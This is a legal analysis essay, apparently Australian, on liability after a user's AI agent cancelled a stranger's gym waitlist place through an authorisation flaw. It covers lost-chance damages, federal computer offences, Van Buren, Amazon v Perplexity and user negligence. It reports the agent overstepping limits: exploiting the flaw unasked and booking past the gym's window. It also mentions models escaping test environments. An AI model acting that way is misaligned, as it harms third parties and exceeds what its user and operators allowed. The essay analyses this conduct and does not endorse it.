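If the gym-goer could establish a duty, or sued the gym under a contract instead, Bird or the gym might reply that nobody can put a value on a place in a queue. English judges rejected a similar argument in *Chaplin v. Hicks* (1911). Hicks, an actor and theatrical manager, had run a newspaper competition for twelve three-year acting engagements. About 6,000 women sent in photographs. Readers' votes reduced the field to 50, and Hicks was to choose the winners from those. Chaplin came first in her section, but his letter inviting her to an appointment reached her in Dundee too late to get to London. The other 49 finalists attended, and he chose twelve of them. A jury awarded Chaplin £100.

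Hicks argued on appeal that she should receive only a token sum, because she might have won nothing. The Court of Appeal disagreed. Lord Justice Vaughan Williams put the average finalist's chance at about one in four and said that a jury could value it, though not precisely. Lord Justice Fletcher Moulton said that "expulsion from a limited class of competitors" could be a very substantial injury. The prizes were three-year engagements paying £5, £4 or £3 a week, worth about £624 on average. A 12-in-50 chance of winning that amount was worth roughly £150. The jury's lower figure is reasonable, since Chaplin would have had to work for the money and could earn a living elsewhere.

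The same method works for the gym, using invented numbers. If the class was worth $30 to the gym-goer and first place gave a 70 per cent chance of getting in, the expected loss is 0.7 × $30 = $21. If rejoining at the back left a 10 per cent chance, the loss falls to (0.7 − 0.1) × $30 = $18. In the first case, if the gym-goer would have paid $25 on getting in, the loss is only 0.7 × ($30 − $25) = $3.50.

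These are estimates from before the class. By the time of a trial, the vendor's records might show that nobody had dropped out, in which case the gym-goer lost nothing by being removed. If someone had dropped out, the gym-goer would very probably have got the place, and the true loss would be closer to $30 than to $21.

*Chaplin* was a contract case, and the gym-goer had no contract with Bird. This matters because a person who proves a breach of contract but no loss still wins a token sum, but a negligence claimant who cannot prove damage receives nothing. Mondaq's *What is a loss of opportunity* explains that damage is the "gist of the action" in negligence. Australian law does count some lost chances as damage outside contract. Jackson writes in *Some Thoughts About Causation* that a court can award damages in contract, in tort or under a statute for the loss of a "valuable commercial opportunity",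 meaning a chance to make money or avoid losing it. In an appeal summarised by Queensland Judgments, the judges unanimously held that a lost opportunity may be compensated even if its chance of success was below 50 per cent.

The word "commercial" is a problem for the gym-goer, because people pay for exercise classes and lose no income by missing one. Even if a court overlooked that, bringing the claim would probably cost more than $21.

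### When the loss would be worth suing over

Suppose the gym-goer had paid $400 for a non-refundable trip to attend the class. The loss would then be clearly financial. There was already a 30 per cent chance of travelling for nothing, so the removal accounts for at most 0.7 × $400 = $280 of the loss. Courts can compensate wasted spending in contract cases. Australian Contract Law's *Commonwealth v Amann Pty Ltd* describes a dispute in which a company spent heavily to equip itself for a government contract that the Commonwealth then repudiated. An appeal court raised the company's damages from $410,000 to about $6.6 million.

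The gym-goer would have more difficulty, because neither Bird nor the gym had reason to expect anyone to buy a ticket because they had a waitlist place. Fletcher Moulton gave the example of an innkeeper who hires out a carriage to a man visiting his dying father. The carriage breaks down, the son arrives too late, and the disappointed father has cut him out of his will. The innkeeper does not owe the son the inheritance, because the parties to a carriage hire would not have contemplated that kind of loss. A court might add that the gym-goer could have waited for a confirmed place or bought a refundable ticket, which also weakens the claim that they were vulnerable.

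Suppose the waitlist was for a professional course, and completing the course would have brought the gym-goer $10,000 of extra work. A 70 per cent chance of that is worth $7,000, enough to justify a lawsuit, and the lost chance is plainly commercial. The loss is still purely economic, so the claimant would need to establish a duty of care, but knowledge would be easier to prove against a vendor that sold its software for booking professional courses.

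If the lost booking is a medical appointment and the patient's illness gets worse because of the delay, the damage is a personal injury, and the special restrictions on claims for economic loss no longer apply. But courts are much less willing to compensate a lost chance of better health than a lost chance of money. In 2005 the House of Lords ruled by three to two against a man whose chance of surviving ten years had fallen from 42 to 25 per cent after a doctor missed his cancer. Ireland's Supreme Court had allowed a similar claim a few weeks earlier. The High Court of Australia also rejected such a claim in *Tabet v Gett* (2010).

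Under that view, the patient must prove that the appointment would more likely than not have prevented the injury, and then receives full damages. A waitlist makes this harder to prove. If first place gave a 70 per cent chance of being seen, and treatment would have worked in 70 per cent of cases, the combined chance is 49 per cent, and the patient could receive nothing. If the vendor's records showed that an appointment did become free, only the 70 per cent chance that treatment would have worked would matter, and the claim could succeed.

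### Giving the place back

The best remedy would have been for the vendor or the gym to restore the gym-goer's place by hand before the class began. A court can order someone to undo a wrong, but it was unlikely to hear a dispute about a waitlist in time.

If a vacancy had already gone to the person who was second, even a prompt correction would have taken a confirmed place from someone who had done nothing wrong. The gym could have avoided this by admitting one extra person. After the class, it could have offered the removed gym-goer a free session or first place on another waitlist, which would probably have been more useful to them than $21. Making Bird hand over what he gained would achieve nothing, because moving up one position did not get him into the class.

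All of these remedies depend on someone knowing that something went wrong, and The Next Web found no sign that anyone had told the gym-goer. They are unlikely to have worked it out alone, because people on waitlists often don't get in, so a deleted entry would look much like bad luck. Even if they noticed the entry was gone, they might have blamed a glitch or their own mistake.

The agent gave Bird a user identifier that the vendor could match to an account, and the gym presumably had an email address for its customer. If neither used this information, the person with the right to sue would never learn that they had it. Evidence can also disappear in the meantime, since many companies delete server logs after a set period.

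### Many small losses

ASD warned organisations that AI agents might exploit flaws "at speed and scale". If agents removed 10,000 people from waitlists and each lost the hypothetical $21, they would lose $210,000 in total, but none of them would have good reason to sue alone. Group claims, in which one case decides the rights of many people, are meant for this situation.

*Mallonland* was a group claim that shows two of the difficulties. Combining the farmers' claims did not create a duty of care, so they all lost. The trial judge had also refused to award a single sum for the whole group. According to Chambers' *Mallonland Pty Ltd & Anor v Advanta Seeds Pty Ltd*, he reasoned that whether and how much each farmer had lost were individual questions, unlike in a case where everyone had paid the same illegal fee. Waitlist losses also vary, but they would be easier to calculate than lost harvests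 because the vendor's database should show each person's position and how many places became free.

A regulator with power over the vendor would deal better with losses this small. It could act before a customer discovers the harm, and could press the vendor to fix the flaw and notify the people affected. It could also seek a penalty based on the seriousness of the failure instead of the price of a class. A single lost place on a gym waitlist would probably not attract its attention, but a flaw that let agents remove thousands of people might.

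## Whether the removal was a computer crime, and whose

The low value of a waitlist place would probably help defeat a civil claim, but it matters much less in criminal law. Computer crime statutes protect data, and deleting a record can be an offence even if the record was worthless. However, the offences closest to the gym case also require a guilty state of mind, and a prosecution of Bird would probably fail on that requirement.

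### The federal offences

Australia's federal computer offences are in Part 10.7 of the Criminal Code, and two of them could apply to the removal. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Criminal Code Act 1995* (2026) gives the text in force on 18 February 2026, about ten weeks before the removal probably happened.

| | Impairment offence (section 477.2) | Restricted-data offence (section 478.1) |
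|---|---|---|
| What the person causes | Unauthorised modification of any data held in a computer | Unauthorised access to, or modification of, restricted data |
| State of mind about the access or modification | Probably recklessness, under the Code's default rules | Intention |
| State of mind about the lack of authority | Knowledge | Knowledge |
| State of mind about impairing data | Recklessness | None, because impairment is not an element |
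| Maximum penalty | 10 years in prison | 2 years in prison |

"Modification" means altering, removing or adding to data. It is "unauthorised" if the person "is not entitled to cause" it. An ulterior purpose alone does not make it unauthorised. "Restricted data" is data in a computer behind an access control system, such as a login. Impairment can mean making data harder to reach or less reliable. A person "causes" a modification if their conduct "substantially contributes" to it, so a prosecutor would not have to show that Bird sent the cancellation request himself.

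The Code defines the three states of mind. People intend a result if they mean to bring it about or are aware that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. They know a fact if they are aware of it. They are reckless about a fact if they are aware of a substantial risk that it is true and unjustifiably take that risk. Someone who walks off with a coat they know belongs to a stranger has knowledge, and someone who thinks it may well be a stranger's and takes it anyway is reckless. Someone who never wonders whose coat it is may be careless, which is not enough for either computer offence.

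*Commonwealth Computer Offences*, a summary by a committee of the Parliament of Australia, lists section 477.2 under the heading "Malware infections". The section's wording is much broader than the heading and easily covers deleting one waitlist entry.

Victoria has its own version of the impairment offence, section 247C of the Crimes Act 1958, and the federal Code leaves state law in place. The Victorian offence does not change the answer, because the prosecution must prove that the defendant knew the modification was unauthorised, according to *Have you been charged with Unauthorised Modification of Data to Cause Impairment?*, a guide by the defence firm Criminal Solicitors Melbourne.

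### Booking too early

A new booking adds data, so it counts as a modification. It is less clear whether Bird was entitled to make the early bookings, since the gym restricted only how far ahead he could book. A prosecutor could argue that he was entitled to book only dates inside the window.

The impairment offence is a poor fit because an early booking leaves the other records accurate and available. The restricted-data offence fits better, since the bookings presumably sit behind a login, but it requires Bird to have intended the booking and known that he was not entitled to it. He apparently had not asked for the first early bookings, so they meet neither requirement.

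Later requests could be different, because once Bird knew that the agent could get around the limit, asking for another class outside the window would have been intentional. But he might still have believed, as many people would, that the gym allowed any date its system accepted, so a jury might well have a reasonable doubt about his guilt.

### Cancelling the stranger's place

Most of the physical elements are easy to prove. The agent removed data from a computer, and Bird had no right to cancel another customer's entry. A court could well find that he contributed substantially by setting up the agent, especially if he asked about moving up before it acted.

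The impairment requirement is also fairly easy to meet. With the entry gone, the waitlist no longer showed who had joined it and in what order. Under section 477.2, the prosecution doesn't have to prove actual impairment if the accused was reckless about it.

It is less certain that the entry was restricted data. Bird's lawyer could argue that no control stopped a logged-in member from making the cancellation. The prosecutor could reply that the definition depends on whether a control restricts access to the data, and the login did that by keeping the general public out. The prosecutor's reading seems better, because a control that fails against one kind of request is still a control. The doubt affects only the lesser offence, because section 477.2 covers any data held in a computer.

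Both offences, however, require knowledge that the modification was unauthorised, and Bird learned of the removal only when the agent told him about it. If the agent acted before he asked anything, as The Next Web reported, he hadn't thought about the stranger's entry when it was removed. If he asked first, his question shows that he wanted to move up, and perhaps he didn't much care how. But even if he suspected that the agent might do something improper, that would only be recklessness about whether the change was authorised, which falls short of knowledge. Florian Roth's criticism that Bird pointed the agent at the exploit would matter in a criminal court only if Bird already knew about the exploit, and according to the published messages he heard about it from the agent.

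If a human had written the agent's message to Bird, it would have been close to a confession. But the offences apply to a person, and nothing in Part 10.7 treats information in a program as its user's knowledge. Bird arguably caused the removal without the knowledge the offences require, and the state cannot charge the software, which is the gap that Ayres and Balkin worried about.

If a human friend had borrowed Bird's login and knowingly deleted the entry, the friend could have been guilty, and police could have asked whether Bird had helped or encouraged the crime. An accessory has to assist an offence by another person, so Bird could not be an accessory to a deletion by software.

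Anthropic and Steinberger are no easier to convict. The prosecution could argue that the model and OpenClaw contributed substantially to the removal, but neither maker knew that an agent was about to cancel this entry. Knowing that agents sometimes exploit flaws is only awareness of a risk. The Code also sets a penalty of up to three years in prison for supplying data with the intention that it be used in a serious computer offence, but nobody has suggested that either maker intended this.

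If Bird's account is true, the removal was very probably an unauthorised modification of data, and nobody committed either offence by causing it. People may find that answer unsatisfactory, but it is fairly definite. *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) therefore overstates the uncertainty in a criminal case like this one. Stan wrote a week before the gym story that the law would be clear if a person had done what the escaped OpenAI and Anthropic models did, but that nobody could say who was liable for an autonomous agent.

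### Testing the flaw again, and trying to undo it

The published accounts describe one cancellation of a stranger's place. If Bird had asked for a second cancellation to confirm the flaw, he would have known by then what the request did and that the entry was not his. Wanting to help the vendor would not have given him a right to delete it. The Code's rule on ulterior purposes protects people who have a bad reason for doing something they are entitled to do, but the Code has no equivalent rule that lets a good motive make up for the lack of entitlement.

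He could have checked the flaw with much less legal risk by having a willing friend join a waitlist and trying to cancel the friend's place. The vendor might still have objected to an uninvited test of its software, but no stranger would have lost anything.

In the attempted repair, Bird deliberately asked the agent to change another customer's position. Of his requests, this was the one he most clearly intended to affect someone else's record, but he meant it to help that person, and prosecuting him for it would be perverse. The server refused the request, so there was no completed modification offence. An attempt requires intention and knowledge, and Bird presumably thought he was correcting a mistake, without considering whether his account had permission to do so.

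### Whether a missing check amounts to permission

The analysis so far has assumed that Bird was not entitled to cancel the entry, but his lawyer could dispute this. The vendor decided, through its code, what each account could do, and the server identified Bird's account and carried out the request. Nobody guessed a password or broke through a barrier. On this view, users can be expected to follow only the software's rules, and nobody should face prison for breaking a rule that the owner never wrote into the system.

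The best authority for this argument is the US Supreme Court's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, agreed to search a licence-plate database for about $5,000. The request was part of an FBI sting. He used his own valid login, but department policy allowed searches only for law enforcement. A jury convicted him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking statute, and he received 18 months in prison.

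The Supreme Court reversed the conviction. The CFAA covers a person who has permission to use a computer and then obtains or alters information that they are "not entitled so to obtain or alter". Justice Barrett, writing for the majority, described a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", in which a person either can or cannot enter a system or a particular area of it. Van Buren could access the licence-plate records, so his corrupt motive did not make the search a crime under that provision. She added that if every breach of a computer-use policy were criminal, "millions of otherwise law-abiding citizens" would be criminals, including people who use a false name on Facebook.

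Bird could argue that the cancellation gate was up. But Van Buren was allowed to look at licence-plate records for proper reasons, while Bird was not allowed to cancel a stranger's place for any reason. Orin Kerr, a computer crime scholar whose work Barrett cited, said in the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law* that a violation means bypassing a gate that is down and that "the person isn't supposed to bypass". The court did not decide whether the gate has to be technical or whether a written rule can be enough. The EFF, a digital rights group, thinks that most of the opinion points towards technical limits. That reading would help Bird, although the server's refusals to book for other people suggest that the vendor had tried to keep members out of one another's records and overlooked cancellations.

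The Australian wording is less favourable to him. Barrett's reading depended heavily on the word "so", which she took to refer back to the use of a computer that the person is authorised to access. Without it, she wrote, the statute could be read to include "all kinds of limitations" on a person's entitlement. The Australian definition has no "so" and refers only to a person who is "not entitled to cause that access, modification or impairment", which leaves a court freer to consider the gym's rules and what its members would understand them to be. The provision on ulterior purposes might protect someone like Van Buren, depending on how the court described the limits of his permission, but it would not help someone who had no right to delete the record.

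South Australian law is more explicit on this point. According to the Law Handbook's *Computer offences*, a modification is unauthorised unless the person making it owns the data or has the owner's express or implied permission. It is hard to see how a vendor's oversight could imply permission to delete other customers' bookings.

A simpler objection is that nearly every successful intrusion involves a computer accepting a request that its owner would have wanted it to refuse. If acceptance amounted to permission, nearly all successful hacking would be legal.

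Fair warning is still a serious concern, because users cannot read the code and often don't read the terms. In Australia the knowledge requirement addresses much of this concern, because someone who presses a working button and honestly believes that the site allows it does not know that the modification is unauthorised. The missing check therefore helps Bird more as evidence of what a user believed than as a source of permission. It also helps him far more with the early bookings than with the cancellation, since nobody needs a warning to know that they may not cancel a stranger's place.

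### Amazon v Perplexity

An American dispute raises a similar question about an AI agent that has the customer's permission but not the site's. Perplexity, an AI company, makes Comet, a web browser with an assistant that can shop for its user. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not authorised to use the store. Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon identify and block it. In November 2025 Amazon sued under the CFAA and California's equivalent statute.

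On 9 March 2026 a federal district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is pending. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court thought Amazon would probably win because Perplexity lacked Amazon's authorisation, regardless of what the customers had allowed. The order never took effect. According to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put it on hold the following week.

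The judges found the case awkward. John Hinderaker said that the 1986 statute was "not really built" to consider AI, and asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" Stockopedia also reported Eric Tung's suggestion that the user might be handing Perplexity a key that it then used to enter Amazon's computers.

On 4 August the court used a different analogy and threw out the injunction. The CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and the court held that the assistant, however advanced, was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Comet's assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The court concluded that the user was accessing Amazon's computers, so Amazon was unlikely to win its claim that Perplexity had done so. It also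 invoked the rule of lenity, under which courts read unclear criminal statutes in favour of the accused, because Amazon's theory might expose ordinary users to prosecution.

Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider its August ruling. The company argued that the ruling weakened website owners' control over the terms on which AI agents enter their systems, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*. A software industry association supported the request and complained of "profound uncertainty" about when an operator is responsible for its agent, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court rejected Amazon's request on 10 September. The August ruling sent the lawsuit back to the district court without finally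 deciding Amazon's claims.

If the gym case had happened in California, the ruling would help Anthropic and Steinberger. OpenClaw seems to have run on Bird's own computer and sent requests to the vendor from there, while Claude made the decisions elsewhere. That resembles Comet's arrangement, so a court could conclude that Bird, not the makers, had accessed the vendor's server. However, Ropes & Gray warns that the court left open whether a different design or a more autonomous agent would change the result. Comet's assistant could not operate without a user's direction, whereas Bird says his agent tried a flaw on a stranger without being told to.

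The decision is much less useful on whether the removal was authorised. Comet's customers wanted to shop through their own accounts, and the dispute was over Amazon's objection to the tool. Bird could authorise his agent to use his own account but not to change someone else's booking. The court also said it was not deciding whether Perplexity could avoid liability in tort.

An Australian court would not have to follow the ruling and would apply a different test. The CFAA provision is about who accesses a computer, whereas Part 10.7 is about who causes the access or modification, and several people can contribute substantially to the same event. A model developer could not escape the Australian offences merely by showing that its servers never contacted the booking system. Its defence would depend much more on showing that it lacked the required knowledge.

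The American ruling could help or hurt users. In comments appended to McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, law professor Eric Goldman asks where Perplexity's customers stand if Perplexity itself is not liable. The court wanted to spare users from criminal liability, but its opinion names them as the people doing the accessing. Prosecutors could quote that opinion against a user who knowingly directs an agent into someone else's records.

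### What if Bird had known?

If Bird had already discovered that members could cancel one another's places, and had told the agent to use the flaw to move him up, his conduct would probably have satisfied every element of both offences, subject to the argument over restricted data. He would have contributed substantially to the removal, intended it and known that he had no right to make it, even if he had left the agent to work out the exact request.

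His intent is harder to judge if the instruction was vaguer. If he knew about the flaw and told the agent to get him into the class by any means, a jury might infer that he meant it to remove people. But if he honestly expected it to keep to the ordinary options, he was at most reckless about whether it would do something unauthorised, even though he knew about the flaw.

The case for charging Bird would have been clearest if he had instead welcomed the news and told the agent to remove the two people still ahead of him, because the agent had just explained what a cancellation did and whose entry it had deleted. If the vendor had fixed the flaw in the meantime and the server had refused the requests, Bird could still have been charged with attempt, because under the Code an attempt can be criminal even when the full offence is impossible.

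In the most troubling variation, Bird says nothing, leaves the agent connected and gives it another waitlist task the next week, knowing that it has already deleted a stranger's entry. If it does so again without being asked, he may have been reckless, even badly so. But the Code requires him to have known that an unauthorised modification would occur, and a substantial risk of one is not enough. A user could therefore run an agent with a record of this behaviour and commit neither offence, although that record would strengthen a civil claim of carelessness.

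### Reporting the flaw

Bird's email to the vendor is not a defence. The exceptions in Part 10.7 cover people acting under warrants and similar official powers, and certain intelligence and defence personnel. None protects a person who alters data without authority and then admits it. If Bird had committed an offence, it would have been complete when the entry disappeared.

The report could still have affected any decision to prosecute and any sentence. Australian prosecutors consider whether a case is in the public interest, and a small loss followed by prompt disclosure is a good reason not to prosecute. After a conviction, a court takes account of remorse, efforts to repair the harm and cooperation with investigators. These factors would matter a great deal in practice, since the ten-year maximum is meant for conduct far worse than deleting one waitlist entry.

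The email could help either side. It fits Bird's statement that the removal surprised him, but a person who had knowingly used the flaw might also report it out of regret or fear of discovery. It could also give a prosecutor a written description of the flaw and of its use through Bird's account. The agent's earlier messages would be better evidence of what Bird knew, because they show what the agent had told him and when.

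## The user's duty to take care

A negligence claim against Bird would concern his own conduct in connecting an AI agent to his gym account, giving it a job and leaving it to work. The removed gym-goer would have to prove that Bird owed them a duty of care, that he failed to take precautions a reasonable person would have taken, and that this failure caused their loss. They could succeed without showing that the agent's acts counted as Bird's or that he knew what it was about to do.

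Judges developed these elements, and Part X of Victoria's Wrongs Act 1958 now modifies them. Fitzroy Legal Service's *The Law Handbook 2024* (2024) says that Part X mostly excludes transport injuries, work injuries, and illnesses from dust or tobacco. A lost place on a waitlist resembles none of these, and the Act's definition of harm includes economic loss.

The claim would probably fail on the first element, because people rarely owe strangers a duty to protect them from purely economic loss. If a court did find a duty, the other elements would decide the case. They would also matter a great deal if an agent had cancelled a medical appointment and the patient had become seriously ill. They are therefore considered below on the assumption that Bird owed the gym-goer a duty.

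### Is the law already clear?

Jeannie Paterson, a law professor at the University of Melbourne, thinks that anyone who develops or deploys an AI agent is liable if it harms somebody, because the harm was foreseeable even if they did not intend it. Amprazis (2026) quotes her in translation in *Τελικά ποιος είναι υπεύθυνος για παράνομες πράξεις*, an article about the gym case on a Greek technology site.

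The Greek verb, αναπτύσσω, can mean "develop" or "deploy", and the choice changes who is liable. The developer would be Anthropic or Steinberger, while Bird deployed this agent. "Deploy" seems more likely, because someone who says "if I" is more naturally imagining herself putting an agent to work than building one. Paterson also knows the distinction. University of Melbourne's *Contractual Liability for AI Agents and Assistants* (2026), a summary of her May lecture, refers to "developer or deployer firms". But Amprazis also discusses programmers who don't know their legal obligations, which suggests he took her to mean developers, and the translation alone doesn't show which she meant. Even "develop" might loosely cover Bird, since he assembled his assistant from OpenClaw, Claude and a gym login.

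If Paterson meant people who deploy agents, she is right that negligence doesn't require an intention to harm. But foreseeable harm isn't enough for liability. Every driver can foresee a collision, and a careful driver who has one usually isn't liable. In the short quotation, Paterson doesn't mention what precautions a reasonable person would take, and she treats the harm as foreseeable without saying who could have foreseen it or when.

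Amprazis contrasts her view with that of the director of the university's Centre for AI and Digital Ethics, which Paterson co-founded. The director sees a lot of room for legal and moral ambiguity. Delaney's firm, Thomsons, argues that many AI agents don't behave the same way twice, which complicates questions of foreseeability, reasonableness and control. *The Perp Walk* (Neely, 2026) objects that an injured person who is told "the company is responsible" learns little about what they must prove or who will pay. In December, *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) still identified essential gaps in liability, especially for model developers.

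The two sides disagree less than it seems, because Paterson was stating a general rule and the others doubt how it applies to particular facts. Australian courts have had little opportunity to clarify this. In *Agentic AI* (2026), the law firm Mallesons said that early in the year it knew of no Australian case about liability for an AI agent.

English lawyers have taken a similar position. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group, published a non-binding statement on liability for AI harms. Pinsent Masons reports that it describes circumstances in which individuals and businesses could be liable for harm they did not intend. According to Pinsent Masons, an earlier draft added that people who develop, deploy or operate AI would usually not be liable unless they had been negligent. Fintoni, in *Am I Responsible For My Irresponsible Ai Agent?*, therefore goes too far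 in telling businesses that "you carry that risk, whatever instruction you gave", since the instruction can decide the case under negligence law.

### What exactly did Bird have to foresee?

Under section 48(1) of the Wrongs Act, as quoted in notes on the student website StudentVIP, a person is negligent in failing to take precautions against a risk only if they knew or ought to have known of it, the risk was "not insignificant", and a reasonable person in their position would have taken those precautions. Far-fetched or fanciful risks count as insignificant.

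Whether the first condition is met depends on how specifically a court describes the risk. Almost nobody could have foreseen that the agent would find a missing check on cancellations and test it on whoever was first in the queue. A court could instead describe the risk as an AI agent doing something wrong, which almost anyone could have foreseen, but that is too vague for a user to know what to guard against.

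The High Court of Australia dealt with a similar problem in *Chapman v Hearse* (1961). Chapman caused a crash that left him lying on the road. A doctor stopped to help him, and a second driver, Hearse, hit and killed the doctor. Chapman argued that he could not have foreseen the doctor's death. The court held that a consequence of the same general character had to be foreseeable, but the exact sequence of events did not.

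The harm in the gym case can fairly be described in general terms as an agent getting around a shared booking system's rules at another customer's expense. Abungu (2026) calls foreseeability "a vexing question" when an autonomous agent directly causes the harm. The question is difficult, but less so than the unpredictability of agents suggests. A user may foresee the general kind of harm without predicting exactly what the agent will do, just as a dog owner may well know that the dog bites without knowing whom it will bite.

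### What users knew in April, August and December

A court must judge Bird by what he could have known when he set the agent to work. *Slippery When Wet*, by Hunt & Hunt, describes a Victorian case about an injury at Monash University's Caulfield campus, in which the court refused to use hindsight to set the standard of care. The date of the removal therefore matters, and the AI Incident Database gives it as 30 April 2026.

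By then there were warnings, mostly for businesses. The Australian law firm Mallesons had written that agents often look for workarounds when they meet an obstacle, "sometimes even hacking their way around security measures", and that they had deleted the code of more than a few developers. Thomson Geer, another Australian law firm, also mentioned known cases of agents deleting data.

On 30 April itself, an Australian Signals Directorate (2026) update on the hacking abilities of new models reported British tests in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos had completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in some runs. Mythos was a different model from the one Bird named, and few people booking exercise classes read security notices for organisations. An ordinary user at the time would have expected mistakes such as booking the wrong class or the wrong day, but probably could not have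 been expected to foresee an attack on a stranger's booking.

By early August the risk was much easier to see, because SBS News' *'Literally terrifying'* had covered the break-in at Hugging Face for a general Australian audience. Even then, a user like Bird, who had asked for a gym class, could have thought a booking assistant was different. Webb, whom SBS interviewed, said OpenAI's system had been told to carry out an attack and had escaped the place where it was supposed to do so.

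The gym story removed much of that excuse, at least for people who had heard about it. More warnings followed, including a reported breach of Medicare's computer security in September. TechRadar's *‘You could be responsible for what your AI does’* reported that one in seven Britons feared an AI agent could get them into legal trouble. Lack of fear would not protect the other six, because the law looks at what people ought to have known. A user who gives an agent the same job in December 2026 would find it hard to argue that harm to another customer was unforeseeable. The law firm quoted by PYMNTS also warns that what counts as reasonable care today may look negligent once standards harden.

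### Does a head of AI have to be more careful?

Under section 58 of the Wrongs Act, people who hold themselves out as having a particular skill must show the greater care that others could reasonably expect from someone with that skill. The section fits a consultant who installs an agent for a client, but it probably does not apply to Bird, who used one at home and offered the gym-goer no expert service.

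His job could still count against him under section 48, which covers risks a person actually knew about and refers to a reasonable person "in the person's position". An electrician who recognises dangerous wiring in his own house cannot claim to know as little about it as his neighbours do. The title of Bird's post, in which Mythos "stopped feeling theoretical", suggests he had already heard that AI models could hack and had thought of it as a remote concern.

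Lawfare published a proposal that users' accountability should grow with their capacity to make informed decisions about deploying AI. Section 48 already leads to much the same result when a user has unusual knowledge, but it makes less allowance for beginners than the proposal would. In *Imbree v McNeilly* (2008), the High Court held a learner driver to the standard of a reasonable driver. By analogy, someone who sets up OpenClaw without understanding it could not expect a lower standard for that reason.

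What Bird saw the agent do may matter more than his job. He told the ABC that he became suspicious when the agent reported booking classes weeks beyond the normal limit, according to Cyber Daily's *Fitness phreak* (2026). Even someone without a career in AI could have concluded from that that the agent did not treat the gym's rules as limits. If Bird had that report before the removal, the risk was foreseeable to him even in April. The risk also seems more than insignificant, because the agent had already ignored one restriction without being asked.

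### Which precautions were reasonable?

Section 48(2) directs a court to consider how likely the harm was, how serious it might be, how burdensome precautions would have been, and how socially valuable the activity was. Suppose there was a 1 per cent chance that a booking task would cost a stranger the hypothetical $21. The expected loss is 0.01 × $21 = 21 cents. Half an hour of supervision would be disproportionate to that loss, but adding a sentence to the instruction would not. Courts don't decide cases by this arithmetic, but it shows why precautions against such a small harm need to take little effort.

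The Australian Signals Directorate's notice of 11 August offers a more detailed standard: low-risk tasks, narrow access and human approval.

Two of these measures would have done little in the gym case. Booking a class is about as low-risk as a task can be, and the agent had only a member's ordinary access. It could cancel other people's entries because of the vendor's mistake. Bird could have limited the agent to alerting him when places became free, but then he would have had to make the bookings himself.

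Requiring human approval fits the case much better. If Bird had required the agent to ask before changing anything on the gym's system, he would probably have seen the proposed cancellation and refused it. But a popular class can fill up while the agent waits for an answer. A sensible compromise would have been to let the agent book freely within the gym's rules and to require approval for anything irreversible or involving another person.

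The notice is evidence of what reasonable care involves, but it only says what people "should" do, and no statute requires an individual to follow it. Even a breach of a statutory duty doesn't always settle a negligence claim, although courts have sometimes treated such a breach as negligent in itself, as Fitzroy Legal Service explains. A judge can decide that official advice is too cautious for ordinary life, or that the circumstances required more. Security agencies write mainly to reduce risk, while a court also has to consider the burden on the user.

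Expert advice can still matter. LSJ, a legal journal in New South Wales, reports that when courts decide what a reasonable person would have done, they consider whether a qualified expert recommended a precaution. Its source is *Farriss v Axford* (2023), an unsuccessful claim by a man injured while operating a boat. Paterson's lecture also covered how government guidance influences firms' liability.

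The notice appeared more than three months after 30 April, which limits how far the gym-goer could rely on it. The notice refers to earlier guidance on adopting AI agents, but the gym-goer would have to show that this guidance was available before the removal and that someone using an agent at home should have known about it.

Fintoni writes that Bird shut the agent down afterwards. That precaution would not prove he had been careless. Under the Wrongs Act, acting differently later doesn't by itself make someone liable, so people can fix a danger without admitting liability.

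### Four ways to give the instruction

Suppose a user says only "book me a class". The request can be carried out lawfully and nothing in it suggests harming anyone, but an agent may still cause harm in carrying it out. In *We don't need to panic about AI*, Quiggin (2026) gives "find Australian medicine statistics" as an example of a prompt that could end in a website breach, and he argues for holding the creators of such systems accountable. A user who gave the booking instruction in April, with no earlier sign of trouble, was probably not negligent. By December, after the August case, the instruction would be just as innocent, but a reasonable user might be expected to add a limit or require approval.

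According to The Next Web, Florian Roth argues that Bird bears more of the blame than the headlines suggested, because he explicitly asked about moving to first place when the gym had no legitimate feature for doing so. Roth has a point, since someone in fourth place on a waitlist knows that people normally move up only when somebody ahead leaves. An agent that tries to fulfil the request anyway has to find a way around the queue.

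But "no" would also have been a reasonable answer to Bird's question. Someone who asks whether a hotel can upgrade them isn't asking it to evict another guest. Bird may not have known that the software had no such feature, and gym staff might have made an exception. However, agents can treat questions as tasks. The Directorate's notice lists ambiguous instructions as one factor that makes unsafe actions more likely, and Bird could have removed the ambiguity by adding "don't change anything yet".

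That omission would probably not have been careless for an ordinary user in April. The case against Bird is much stronger if he asked after learning that the agent had ignored the booking limit. A court could reasonably find that someone already suspicious should have given a clearer instruction or required approval. It could also decide that a few weeks' extra booking time was too minor to warn him that a stranger would lose a place. The first view seems slightly stronger because the precaution would have taken so little effort.

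Roth's argument has a more basic problem if the agent acted first, as The Next Web reports, because the wording of the question would then be irrelevant. The gym-goer would have to criticise Bird for leaving the agent unsupervised instead.

**"Move me up by any means"** is much harder to defend. It signals to the agent that the user cares about the result and not the method, which creates an obvious risk that the agent will use an unfair one. A reasonable person would not give that instruction. A user who did would very probably have breached any duty they owed, even if they imagined nothing worse than the agent pestering the front desk.

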